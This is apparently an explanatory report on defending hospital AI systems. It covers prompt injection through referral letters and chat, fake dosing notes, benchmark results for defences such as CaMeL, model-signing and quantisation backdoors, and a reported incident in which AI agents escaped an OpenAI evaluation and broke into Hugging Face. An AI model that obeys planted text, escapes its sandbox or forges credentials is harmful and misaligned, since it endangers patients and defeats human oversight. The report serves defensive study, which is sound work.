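Early reports on the pilot support part of this. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) both reported that the pilot excluded pain and ADHD drugs, two months before Mindgard published. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, though Doctronic expected this to stop soon. Mindgard's founder told MedCity News that his firm could not prove or disprove that a separate system existed.

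Mindgard sells AI security tools, so it gains from alarming results. But Doctronic did not deny that its chatbot had produced the text, and Pavelle called this a known property of language models. He described it as a single-session problem, which conflicts with Mindgard's account of the stored note, although both agree that other users were unaffected.

The reply about Utah is convincing for renewals but doesn't settle the concern about notes. Pavelle said that outside Utah a licensed doctor reviews any prescription before authorising it, but the false note was meant for that doctor. Excluding controlled drugs would stop the OxyContin request, but a patient could try the same method with another drug, and the doctor would then have to notice the error.

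### Filters and repeated attempts

An input filter examines text before the model reads it. Hauke and colleagues cite research in which filters detected 60–80% of injections and more elaborate protections stopped up to 95% of known attack patterns. Suppose that a filter stops 95% of attempts and an attacker makes 50 independent ones. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%.

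To keep that chance below 5%, the filter would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts.

Hidden text can cause harm only if it gets past the filter and the model follows it. If the model follows it a quarter of the time when it gets through, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls to about 47%. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who resends the same blocked sentence 50 times may achieve nothing, but one who finds a wording that works can use it again.

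The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on how they reach the model. A chatbot user can rewrite a message repeatedly and see each answer. Someone who plants a command in a referral letter may get one try and never learn what happened, unless they can practise on a copy of the product. The 50 attempts would also set off about 47 alarms, so a hospital that counts blocked attempts per user could cut off the account early.

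Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared seven existing defences with one of their own. They added a false passage to medical exam questions and counted how often a previously correct answer changed to the wrong answer the attacker wanted. Two of their eight attacks used instructions, and six used persuasion. The table shows results for single models.

| Defence | Successful attacks, Qwen3.8-27B | Successful attacks, Llama-3.3-70B | Llama's accuracy without an attack |
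|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 52.2% | 83.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 20.1% | 51.0% | 83.6% |
| PromptGuard 2, which flags suspicious records | 18.3% | 27.5% | 83.2% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspicious text | 14.3% | 17.7% | 83.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection | Not tested | 48.9% | 76.5% |
| Sakib's check against the patient's findings | 4.1% | 5.6% | 82.9% |

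The filters were best at catching instructions. They often missed a note claiming that a team of specialists had agreed on the wrong answer, because doctors routinely record that a team has agreed. PromptArmor flagged none of the false passages in two other collections that relied on persuasion.

When PromptGuard 2 flagged a record in these tests, the model gave no answer. That is safer than a wrong answer, but an attacker could put an obvious injection in a patient's letter to stop the model from helping with that patient at all.

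Adding more models did not reliably help. Sakib and colleagues also tested systems in which several models discuss a case like a team of specialists. With Llama, attacks on one such system succeeded in 60.9% of cases, more often than on the single model. The models all read the same false passage, so they tend to make the same mistake. Clusmann and colleagues had a similar result when they asked a second copy of a model to look for malicious content in the images.

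### Training models to resist injection

Developers can also train a model on examples of injected commands so that it learns to follow only the trusted instruction. Meta-SecAlign was trained this way, but the training helped little against these attacks, as the table shows. The model was also less accurate than the standard Llama model on questions without an attack. Such training can't be expected to stop a false specialist opinion, because the opinion contains no command.

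Some models resist attacks better than others. When Clusmann and colleagues added a request to behave ethically, successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 64.8% to 27.8%, but the other three models did not improve significantly. A hospital can't assume that such resistance will last. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in Lee's first experiment, but the refined attack then got the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet to recommend it in four of five runs.

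Hauke and colleagues monitored the model's activations instead of changing the model. A second model translated the activations into plain language, and a third checked the translations for signs of manipulation. This caught 49 of 50 attacks that used the false style guide, whereas checking the answers caught 2. But the method caught only 7 of the 50 control-token attacks that promoted nifedipine, the most successful attack in the study. Like the backdoor detectors, it needs access to the model's internals.

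### Checking the evidence

Sakib's defence checks a record's judgements against its findings instead of looking for suspicious wording. One model first separates the findings, such as symptoms and test results, from the judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgement supports the system's answer, another model checks every judgement against the findings alone. The software deletes the judgements that fail and runs the question again.

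This works because models are often better at checking a claim than at ignoring it. When Sakib and colleagues showed a model the false passage that had just misled it and asked whether the patient's findings supported the passage, the model rejected it in 84–89% of cases. Without the separation, the false passage can serve as evidence for itself, and attacks with the specialist note succeeded in 33–40% of cases instead of 10%.

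Attackers who adapted did considerably better. Sakib and colleagues let an attacker see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times. The attacker succeeded in 27–35% of cases with the defence and 54–84% without it. Much of the gain may come from having more tries, since six independent tries with a 4.1% chance each would succeed in about 22% of cases. The attacker could not use the defence's own models to optimise the text, and access to them might have raised the success rate further.

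The check also sometimes deletes true information. On the hardest set of questions, a correct note raised one system's accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence in place. The checking model tends to reject what it can't confirm, so it may remove a specialist's advice in the rare cases where a doctor needs it most. The tests used exam questions and two open model families, and Sakib and colleagues caution that results may differ with longer patient records and commercial models.

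A hospital can avoid some of these judgements by checking where a document came from. It could have its assistant fetch dosing rules only from a collection that named pharmacists maintain and sign, and treat any rule in a letter or chat as unverified. Checking a list of real regulators would have exposed Mindgard's bulletin. Source checks don't work for referral letters, because the letters come from too many people for the hospital to approve each sender in advance, and a genuine sender may have copied the false text from somewhere else.

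Neither approach detects a false measurement. Sakib's defence treats the findings in the record as true, so if an attacker changes a kidney test result, the checking model will approve a dose that fits the false value.

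## Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

All the defences researchers have tested against prompt injection let some attacks through, so a hospital has to plan for an assistant that obeys an attacker. Security engineers call this approach "assume breach", which *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025) describes as designing a system as if the attacker were already inside the network. The harm a hijacked assistant can do depends on what it can read, send and change.

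### Private data, outside text and a way to act

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. With all three, a sentence in a referral letter could make an assistant collect the patient's test results and email them to a stranger. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. An assistant that can load images from the web can leak data without email, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text. Restricting the assistant to approved channels isn't enough either, because an injected prompt can make it send data through permitted email in a message that looks ordinary (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

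Willison was writing about theft, but an integrity attack needs only a way to change something. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this ability too. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. An agent can also give up one ability to gain another. It could look up a drug on the web, then have its web access turned off before it opens the patient's record.

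Meta doesn't claim that the rule prevents misinformation in an agent's answer, which it considers a less serious outcome. That may be right for an email assistant, but a wrong dose in a clinical summary can kill a patient even if the assistant didn't send or change anything.

### One patient, one session

Suppose the man with the lung clot is ready to go home, and his doctor asks an AI agent to prepare the discharge. The agent has to read his record, draft his instructions and propose a change to his drug list. It also reads the letter from his family doctor, so it has all three of the properties in Meta's rule.

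Least privilege means giving the agent only the access it needs for the task. Amanna and Shinde add that the access should last no longer than necessary. When the doctor opens the discharge screen, the EHR could issue a temporary pass that covers this man's notes, results and drugs and expires when the doctor closes the screen. The pass would not cover other patients, email or the web. It would let the agent queue a proposal but not edit the drug list. A planted command to cancel every patient's anticoagulants would then fail, even if the model tried to follow it.

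The EHR has to enforce these limits itself. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses a simulated record in which the agent must give a patient identifier with every tool call. If the model chooses the identifier, an injected instruction can make it choose another patient's. A safer server takes the identifier from the doctor's session and rejects any other. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) limits its main clinical tools to one patient at a time and logs every call so that testers can replay it. *PhysicianBench* (2026) starts a separate record server for each task and loads it with the relevant patient's record. A live hospital database holds every patient's records, so the EHR has to check each request to get the same protection.

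The assistant's memory needs limits too. Goh and colleagues recommend separating a patient chatbot's memory by user. That isn't enough when the user is a hospital doctor who sees many patients, because a false dose from one patient's letter could reappear in the next patient's discharge.

### Keeping letters away from the model that acts

Limiting the session protects other patients but not the man. To protect him, the designer has to prevent text in the letter from controlling what the agent does. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The table applies their six designs to a discharge assistant.

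| Design | How it could work at discharge | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a few fixed actions, such as opening a standard leaflet, and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action, but only by changing the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the letter | Change the content of the draft, including a dose |
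| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and answers a fixed question, such as whether it mentions an allergy | Cause a false answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads the letter and stores its findings where the planner can't see them | Put a false value among the findings |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before any software opens the letter | Put a false value into the program |
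| Context minimisation | The software turns a patient's message into a search, then deletes the message before the model answers | Cause the wrong search |

Typed fields make the separation stricter. A model without tools could read the family doctor's letter and fill in a form with a drug from a coded list, an action (start, stop or change), a dose and an interval. The model that prepares the proposal would receive only the form, which has no field that could hold a sentence such as "ignore the hospital's dosing rules". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this approach for a chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor, and conclude that the summary could not then contain an injection.

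The form can still contain a false fact, because 30 is as valid a number as 10. It also leaves out genuine advice such as "stop this if his gums bleed", so the doctor still needs the original letter.

A fixed program can then decide which tool calls go ahead. Goh and colleagues put this kind of program between the model and any outside system, and it blocks every action not on the permitted list. For this discharge, the list might allow the agent to read one record, read one letter and file one proposal. The program doesn't interpret language, so no wording in a letter can make it allow an unlisted action. It can still contain programming errors, and someone with a stolen administrator account could rewrite the list.

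### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a code-then-execute design. A planning model writes a program based on the doctor's request and a description of the tools. A second model, which has no tools, reads any letters or results that the program passes to it. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can refuse a tool call on that basis. For example, a hospital could bar any dose that comes from an outside letter unless it matches the pharmacy's table.

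In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on office, banking and travel tasks that several agents carried out together. When each agent used CaMeL, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the share for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that attacks adapted to the model might succeed.

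In every attack that still worked, one agent copied outside text into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. In a hospital, an agent that reads letters could pass a planted command to an agent that prepares prescriptions. After Peters-Gill and colleagues gave outside text its own channel between agents, no attack succeeded.

This protection makes agents less useful. In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Other teams found larger losses with other set-ups. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to zero, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.5% to 30.0%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while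 the paper's own system completed 59. Both papers promote a rival defence, and one of CaMeL's creators co-wrote the Peters-Gill study, so both sets of researchers had a reason to prefer their results.

Most task failures in Peters-Gill's tests occurred because the agent had to plan before it saw any data. If a blood result shows that the patient needs another test, an ordinary agent can order it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that case. The team also saw agents fetch data for a slightly different period from the one requested, after which the program continued normally. At discharge, that error could lead to a dose based on last month's kidney result.

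*INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from a CaMeL-style control, or from Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls. Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models with task-completion figures. The paper limits its conclusion to its own versions of these defences, which worked at the level of shell commands. A single shell command can do almost anything, which may be why restricting shell commands didn't measurably help. A hospital should therefore ask for tests of the actual product, even if it is based on a design that did well elsewhere.

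A more basic problem is that separating the planner from outside text does not prevent a false dose. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow, the choice and order of actions, from data flow, the values those actions use. The separation protects only control flow. CaMeL's rules about where values come from are meant to protect data flow, but both Foerster's and Peters-Gill's teams left them out of their tests. The low attack rates therefore provide little evidence about whether CaMeL would stop a letter from changing 10 mg to 30 mg.

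Foerster and colleagues also describe attacks that push a program into a branch it already contains. If the discharge program reduces the dose when kidney function is poor, a false result can make it select the full dose without adding any new action to the program.

If an EHR offers no suitable tools, an assistant may have to click through its screens. Foerster's protected system for this kind of work kept at most 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models. Rules for clicks are also harder to write, because the same click can save a draft or delete an order depending on what is on the screen.

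### Agents in simulated health records

Clinical benchmarks are a better guide than office and maintenance tasks to how much a hospital would lose by restricting its agents, although most of the 2026 tests here measure ordinary competence. MedAgentBench, which is widely used, has 300 physician-written tasks based on the records of 100 de-identified patients. *Cura 1T* (2026), written by the model's developer, reports that the model completed 94.0% of the tasks, compared with 93.7% for the best rival. Before further training, the model often chose the right action but sent an order that the server rejected because of a missing field or a wrong code. Strict formats catch such mistakes, but an attacker could send a correctly formatted order.

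The score also provides little evidence about prescribing. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that only three of the original tasks require a medication order, so it adds 15 on magnesium and potassium replacement. It uses these to study whether a language model can catch another model's unsafe orders. The simulated server acknowledges each order without saving it, so the study can judge proposed orders but can't follow their effect on the record.

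*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tests agents by making their tools fail, then checks the record to see whether the agent made the required change and avoided every forbidden one. It cites earlier work in which changes went ahead even though the patient's identity didn't match. A hospital could adapt the method to attacks by hiding an instruction in a test patient's letter and comparing the record before and after. Checking only the agent's final answer could miss an extra order that the answer didn't mention.

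### Running the false opioid dose through fixed checks

Prescribing software can check orders against rules that no language model can change. Suppose the family doctor's letter contains the false dose from the Doctronic test, 30 mg of OxyContin every 12 hours, and the patient has never taken an opioid.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Typed dose field | Accepts it, because 30 mg is a valid entry |
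| Ceiling of 40 mg per dose and 80 mg per day | Accepts it, because the order comes to 30 mg per dose and 60 mg per day |
| Starting dose of 10 mg for patients new to opioids | Blocks it, if the record correctly shows no earlier opioid use |
| Allergy rule | Accepts it, unless the record lists a relevant allergy |
| Interaction rule | Warns only if the patient takes another risky drug, such as a sedative |
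| List of drugs the assistant may propose | Blocks it, if the list excludes controlled drugs |
| Prescriber's identity check | Accepts it once the doctor has signed |

The ceiling in the table comes from OxyContin's US label, which reserves larger amounts for patients whose bodies are used to opioids. A hospital that adopted this limit could still miss a dose three times the starting dose. The starting-dose rule catches it but depends on the patient's history, so an attacker might also add a false opioid prescription to the letter. The software should therefore accept previous opioid use only from a source it can verify, such as the hospital's own dispensing records.

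US rules require doctors to prove their identity in two ways, such as a password and a code from a separate device, when they sign an electronic prescription for a controlled drug. This stops an assistant from signing alone, but it doesn't stop the assistant from deceiving the doctor into signing the wrong prescription.

Some harmful changes stay within every limit. The assistant could leave the man's anticoagulant off his discharge list, and dose and interaction rules would not flag the omission because there would be no order to check. It could propose the anticoagulant apixaban at 2.5 mg twice a day, a normal dose for some patients after months of treatment but too low for a new clot. It could also delete the advice to return if he becomes breathless. Requiring the doctor to continue, change or stop every drug on the ward list would catch the missing anticoagulant. The low dose and the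 deleted advice would probably be caught only if the doctor noticed them.

### How reliable a doctor's approval is

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they could have seen that it was wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% and 20% correctly. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, as an attacker would, but reading mammograms is a different task from approving a prescription.

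Warnings have a similar weakness. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49–96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, because the software often warned about minor risks. But people who see frequent warnings learn to dismiss them, which is known as alert fatigue. If doctors override 90% of alerts without considering them, a rule that flags the false opioid dose every time will stop it only one time in ten.

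Blocking an order works better but can delay care. In a trial published in 2010, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested a near-total block on prescribing the anticoagulant warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians who met the block refrained from reordering the drug in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients.

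Blocking only the assistant's proposals should carry less risk. If the software blocks the assistant from proposing OxyContin, a doctor who thinks the patient needs it can still prescribe it directly. This is less convenient for the hospital but doesn't prevent treatment.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists blind confirmation as a way its own rule can fail. Attacks are also likely to be rare. If a doctor approves 20 proposals a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, the doctor will see a malicious one about once every 500 working days, or two years. By then, the doctor will be in the habit of clicking "approve" after seeing thousands of harmless proposals.

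### What the doctor needs to see

A doctor's approval of an order adds protection only if the doctor sees information that the hijacked model did not write. The EHR should read the exact change from the order itself and display it, for example as "OxyContin: none → 30 mg every 12 hours". If the model writes the description, an attacker who controls the model can make it describe a different dose from the one ordered.

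The screen should show the supporting passage next to the change, with the sender and date, and a label if nobody has verified the passage. It could also show the usual starting dose from the pharmacy's table, so the doctor can compare 30 mg with 10 mg without leaving the page.

Omissions need a separate display, because doctors rarely spotted them in the answers that Hauke and colleagues tested. Ordinary software could list the drugs and coded diagnoses that are in the record but not in the draft. It would be less useful for catching a missing warning that appears only in the record's free text.

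The approval must also apply to one fixed version of the order. If the drug, dose or patient changes after the doctor approves the order, the software should cancel the approval and ask again. Otherwise the doctor could approve 10 mg and the pharmacy could receive an order for 30 mg.

Checking the original source doesn't help if the attacker has changed it, for example by falsifying a kidney result. For a high-risk drug, the doctor may need to compare the result with earlier ones or repeat the test before signing.

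## Protecting model files, updates and administrator accounts

Software enforces the limits on what a hijacked assistant can do and runs the screen on which the doctor approves an order. Someone who can replace this software, or the model it controls, can remove the limits before any malicious letter arrives. A hospital therefore has to know that it is running the files it chose and restrict who can change them.

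### From the developer to the hospital server

Suppose the language model that summarised the chart of the man with the lung clot began as a free download, which its developer had uploaded to a public repository. The EHR company downloaded it, trained it further on medical notes and compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. Some hospitals now use it through a cloud service, while others run it on their own servers, often because of privacy rules.

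| Step | What an attacker could replace | How the recipient could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to public repository | The weights, using a stolen developer login | Compare the file with a signature from before the theft |
| Repository to EHR company | The whole model, with a lookalike under a similar name | Check the signer's identity and the hash of the exact version |
| Compression | The compressed copy | Repeat the compression and compare the results |
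| EHR company to cloud service | The model or the software around it | Check the company's signature at every start |
| Cloud service to hospital | The model that answers under a familiar name | Ask for remote attestation, if the service offers it |
| EHR company to hospital server | An update, or the instructions packaged with the model | Check a signature that covers the complete package |

### What a signature covers

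The EHR company can check its download using a hash, a short code that changes whenever the file changes. The company should get the expected hash through a separate channel, because an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can probably also replace the hash posted beside it. A digital signature avoids this problem if the company already knows whose signature to expect.

Sigstore is a common system for signing software. According to *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore ties each signature to an identity that the developer proves by logging in, and it records signatures in a log. A developer who watches the log can spot a signature they didn't make, but until they do, an attacker who has taken over their account can sign files in their name.

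The Model Signing specification from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, describes how to sign the hashes of the files in a model's folder. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue this way, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but enforcing the signature check at download is still manual.

Many developers sign only the model's weights and not the template, which is the text that software adds around each question before passing it to the model. An attacker could add an instruction to the template that would affect every patient's summary while the signature on the weights remained valid. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) concludes that signing the whole package and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack it describes, but that developers on open repositories rarely do this.

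*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing takes too long for the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte, and proposes a faster method. The delay should be tolerable for most hospitals. A server that hashes two gigabytes a second would need about eight minutes for a terabyte and 20 seconds for a 40-gigabyte model.

Even a signature on the whole package can't reveal a backdoor that the model already contained when the developer signed it.

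### Compressed copies

When a model is compressed after the developer signs it, the signature no longer matches the file that the hospital runs. Quantisation, the usual compression method, stores each weight with less precision, for example in about 4 bits instead of 16. This produces a new file with a new hash, often made by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that this person could plant a backdoor during compression and then give the new file an equally valid signature.

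A hospital or vendor could check a compressed copy of a model by compressing the signed original and comparing the hashes. GGUF is a popular format for compressed models. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, such as the processor type and the compiler settings used to build the compression program.

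These settings matter because computers can round the same calculation differently. A tiny difference can change the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes. Liu and Tsai followed the published information for four repositories and could not reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format. Once they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on standard PC processors. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem. Volunteers who maintain Debian, a free operating system, have already made over 96% of its packages reproducible in this way.

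An approximate match is much weaker evidence than an exact match that a model has not been tampered with. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for harmless rounding differences. That would be 140 million weights in a model with 70 billion. Their statistical test did not detect a small, targeted edit.

Even an exact match does not prove that a compressed model is safe, because an attacker can design a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves once compressed. Anyone who then compresses the original correctly will produce the same harmful file. Vendors should therefore test the compressed model they ship, even if they have tested the original.

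### What bills of materials leave out

A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. When researchers find a flaw in one component, a hospital can search its lists instead of asking every supplier. Such lists would have helped in the rush to patch Java in November 2026. An AI bill of materials also lists models and sometimes datasets.

The list identifies components but doesn't show that they are safe. It can name a poisoned dataset, and a vendor that builds on a closed model can't list training data that the developer keeps secret. Liu and Tsai also found that none of the specifications they examined requires a record linking a compressed file to its calibration data, the statistics that guide which weights the program preserves most accurately. One draft standard records the hash of the compression tool, which identifies the tool but doesn't show someone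 with a different machine how to build an equivalent one.

### Malicious model files and packages

A malicious model file can compromise a computer before anyone uses the model. Pickle, an older format for saving Python data, can contain commands that run when a program loads the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and a short description of them, so it has no place for such commands.

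*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared model repositories and found that only Hugging Face had documented, active scanning for malicious files. PyTorch Hub ran code from a model's repository and left the risk to the user. Scanners can also miss malicious files. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose files ran malicious code and then, by design, failed to load. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them.

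Attackers also target the packages that developers install to work with models. In May 2025, ReversingLabs reported fake packages for Alibaba's AI services that hid password-stealing code inside a model file. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a genuine package that lets a program use many language models, and stole credentials from machines that installed them. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes a May 2026 campaign on Hugging Face and npm, a repository of JavaScript packages, but relies on secondary reports of another firm's research.

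Imaging software has similar weaknesses. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that RadiAnt, a program for viewing scans, did not properly verify its update server, so an attacker who controlled the network traffic could have sent the user a malicious update. The same month, the security firm Forescout reported malware disguised as a Philips scan viewer.

The attackers in these cases wanted passwords or control of computers, and none is known to have changed a diagnosis. Clinical AI is at risk because a stolen password may belong to someone who can publish a vendor's next model.

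### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a security test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the incident happened during an evaluation of its models. The agents entered through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's software run their code, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Ordinary configuration mistakes then let the agents go further. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes a shared account that had administrator rights over several groups of servers because of a setup error. The agents also read a signing key and used it to make valid login tokens. They gained permission to change source code and proposed one change to probe the build system.

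Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps. It also found no unauthorised changes to source code, and its published packages matched their expected hashes. noze mentions the hash comparison only for packages and container images (ready-to-run software bundles), so the evidence for the models may be less direct. A hospital that had recorded a model's hash before the breach could have checked its own copy against a fresh download.

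*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that these findings cover only the records investigators examined. According to noze, the July timeline was the victim's own account, without independent forensic confirmation. OpenAI said it was working with CrowdStrike, a security company, to check what the models had done on its own and Hugging Face's networks.

Hospitals or their vendors may download models from such a repository automatically. If software fetches the latest version every time it starts, an attacker's change to a hosted model would reach patients without anyone approving it. A vendor can avoid this by fixing the exact version and keeping its own copy.

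### Updates as a defence and a route of attack

Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the malware exploited, so hospitals that installed the fix promptly had some protection. But an update can also deliver an attack. In 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software before the company signed it, so the update had a valid signature when thousands of customers installed it.

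To prevent this, a vendor can require two people to approve each release. The second person should build the software from source on a separate machine and compare hashes, since someone who only reads a description could approve a file that doesn't match it. The signing key should stay inside a hardware module that signs files without revealing the key. An attacker who controls the computer connected to the module may still be able to request a signature, so the module should also require both approvals.

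Releasing an update in stages limits how many patients a bad one can affect. Suppose a vendor with 200 hospital customers sends an image-reading update to ten of them, and each hospital uses it to read 1,000 scans in the first week. A fault that affects one scan in 1,000 should appear about ten times before the other 190 hospitals install the update. A backdoor meant for one patient at another hospital would probably not appear. Staging also limits the harm from accidental faults, such as the one in the CrowdStrike update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, including many in hospitals.

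The hospital can run the new version on saved cases before activating it, while the old one still serves patients. Goh and colleagues propose that the IT security team verify the model's origin and its backdoor tests, while a clinical committee oversees the tests of its medical performance. They recommend escalating a model that fails, not just rejecting it, because a failure after passing the earlier checks may indicate a sophisticated attack.

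The hospital also needs to be able to restore the previous version quickly, which is called rollback. Attackers can misuse rollback by reinstalling an old version that has a valid signature but a known flaw. The update software should reject versions below a signed minimum version number, and the vendor should raise that minimum each time it fixes a serious flaw.

Testing updates before installing them leaves known flaws open for longer. Vendors could shorten this delay by releasing security fixes separately from model changes. A hospital could then install the fix within days and take several weeks to test the new model.

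### Proving which software is running

A signed file gives little protection if the computer that checks it is compromised. Secure start-up addresses this by making each program check the signature of the next one before running it. The built-in firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the operating system. A hospital can extend the chain to the AI software and the model file.

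A security chip can also keep a record of what the computer started. For each component *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, it calculates

*m*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*m*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *H*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>)),

where *H* is the hash function, *m*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the record so far, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing any component, or the order in which they start, changes the final record. Malicious software that starts later can't restore the earlier value.

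In remote attestation, another computer requests this record and sends a fresh random number with the request. The chip signs the record and the number together, so an attacker can't replay an old answer. Before sending any patient data, the hospital compares the record with the value for the software it approved. This check reveals a replaced program, but it can't reveal a flaw in the approved one, and it may miss an attacker who breaks in after start-up.

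### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor, so a cloud company's administrators can't read a patient's chart while the model summarises it. Amanna and Shinde propose combining confidential computing with remote attestation for healthcare AI. They work for Google Cloud, and their design runs on its products.

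Their paper overstates the protection by describing it as effective even against physical attacks on the hardware. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read traffic between the processor and its memory, in an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, including a key used for Intel's attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is more of a concern from a dishonest data-centre worker than from a distant ransomware gang.

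Confidential computing also doesn't protect against commands planted in a referral letter, because the protected model still processes the letter. Nor does it stop an attacker from using a doctor's stolen login, since the system can't distinguish the attacker from the doctor.

Confidential computing seems to slow models only modestly. Phala, a company that sells it, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries on one Nvidia chip. That figure doesn't include staff time. Every legitimate update changes the expected attestation record, so hospital staff must approve the new value each time. If they forget, the hospital's security check could take the tool offline.

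A hospital that mainly fears a cloud company's insiders may find this worthwhile, but one that still lets staff log in from home with only a password would probably gain more from fixing that first.

### Administrator accounts and vendors' remote access

An administrator of the hospital's AI server can replace the model, the program that checks its signature and the list of approved hashes, so that every check on the server still succeeds. An administrator of a central management system can do the same to thousands of computers at once. Attackers reportedly used this kind of power against Stryker.

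Vendors often have administrator access so they can repair equipment remotely. In 2024, a ransomware group attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. Amanna and Shinde report that the attackers got in with stolen credentials for a remote-access portal that reportedly lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They then moved through the network and disrupted billing for weeks, which signing the company's models would not have prevented.

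A hospital can keep a vendor's connection closed until staff open it for a named engineer to make a specific repair. The connection should reach only the equipment under repair, require a second proof of identity and close automatically. The accounts that programs use need similar limits. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials caused much of the damage at Hugging Face, and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials.

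The hospital can require a second administrator to approve actions that affect many machines. Microsoft's Intune has an option for this. The hospital should also keep the approved hashes on a separate system, run by different people, so that an attacker who controls the AI server can't change both the model and its hash. Small hospitals may not have enough staff to divide the work this way and might have to pay an outside firm to act as the second approver, which would give another company access.

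### Old devices and separate networks

Some scanners run operating systems that no longer receive security fixes, and replacing a working scanner is expensive. A hospital can instead put such a scanner on a separate part of the network, behind a gateway that lets it send images to the archive and blocks nearly everything else. An infected office computer then can't reach the scanner directly.

The connections that the gateway allows are still a risk. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that fetched approved software packages for them. Artifactory's maker didn't know about the flaw. Willison (2026) notes that a later release fixed eight flaws that OpenAI was credited with finding. A hospital that uses a similar program to supply an isolated AI server should treat it as part of the barrier and patch it quickly.

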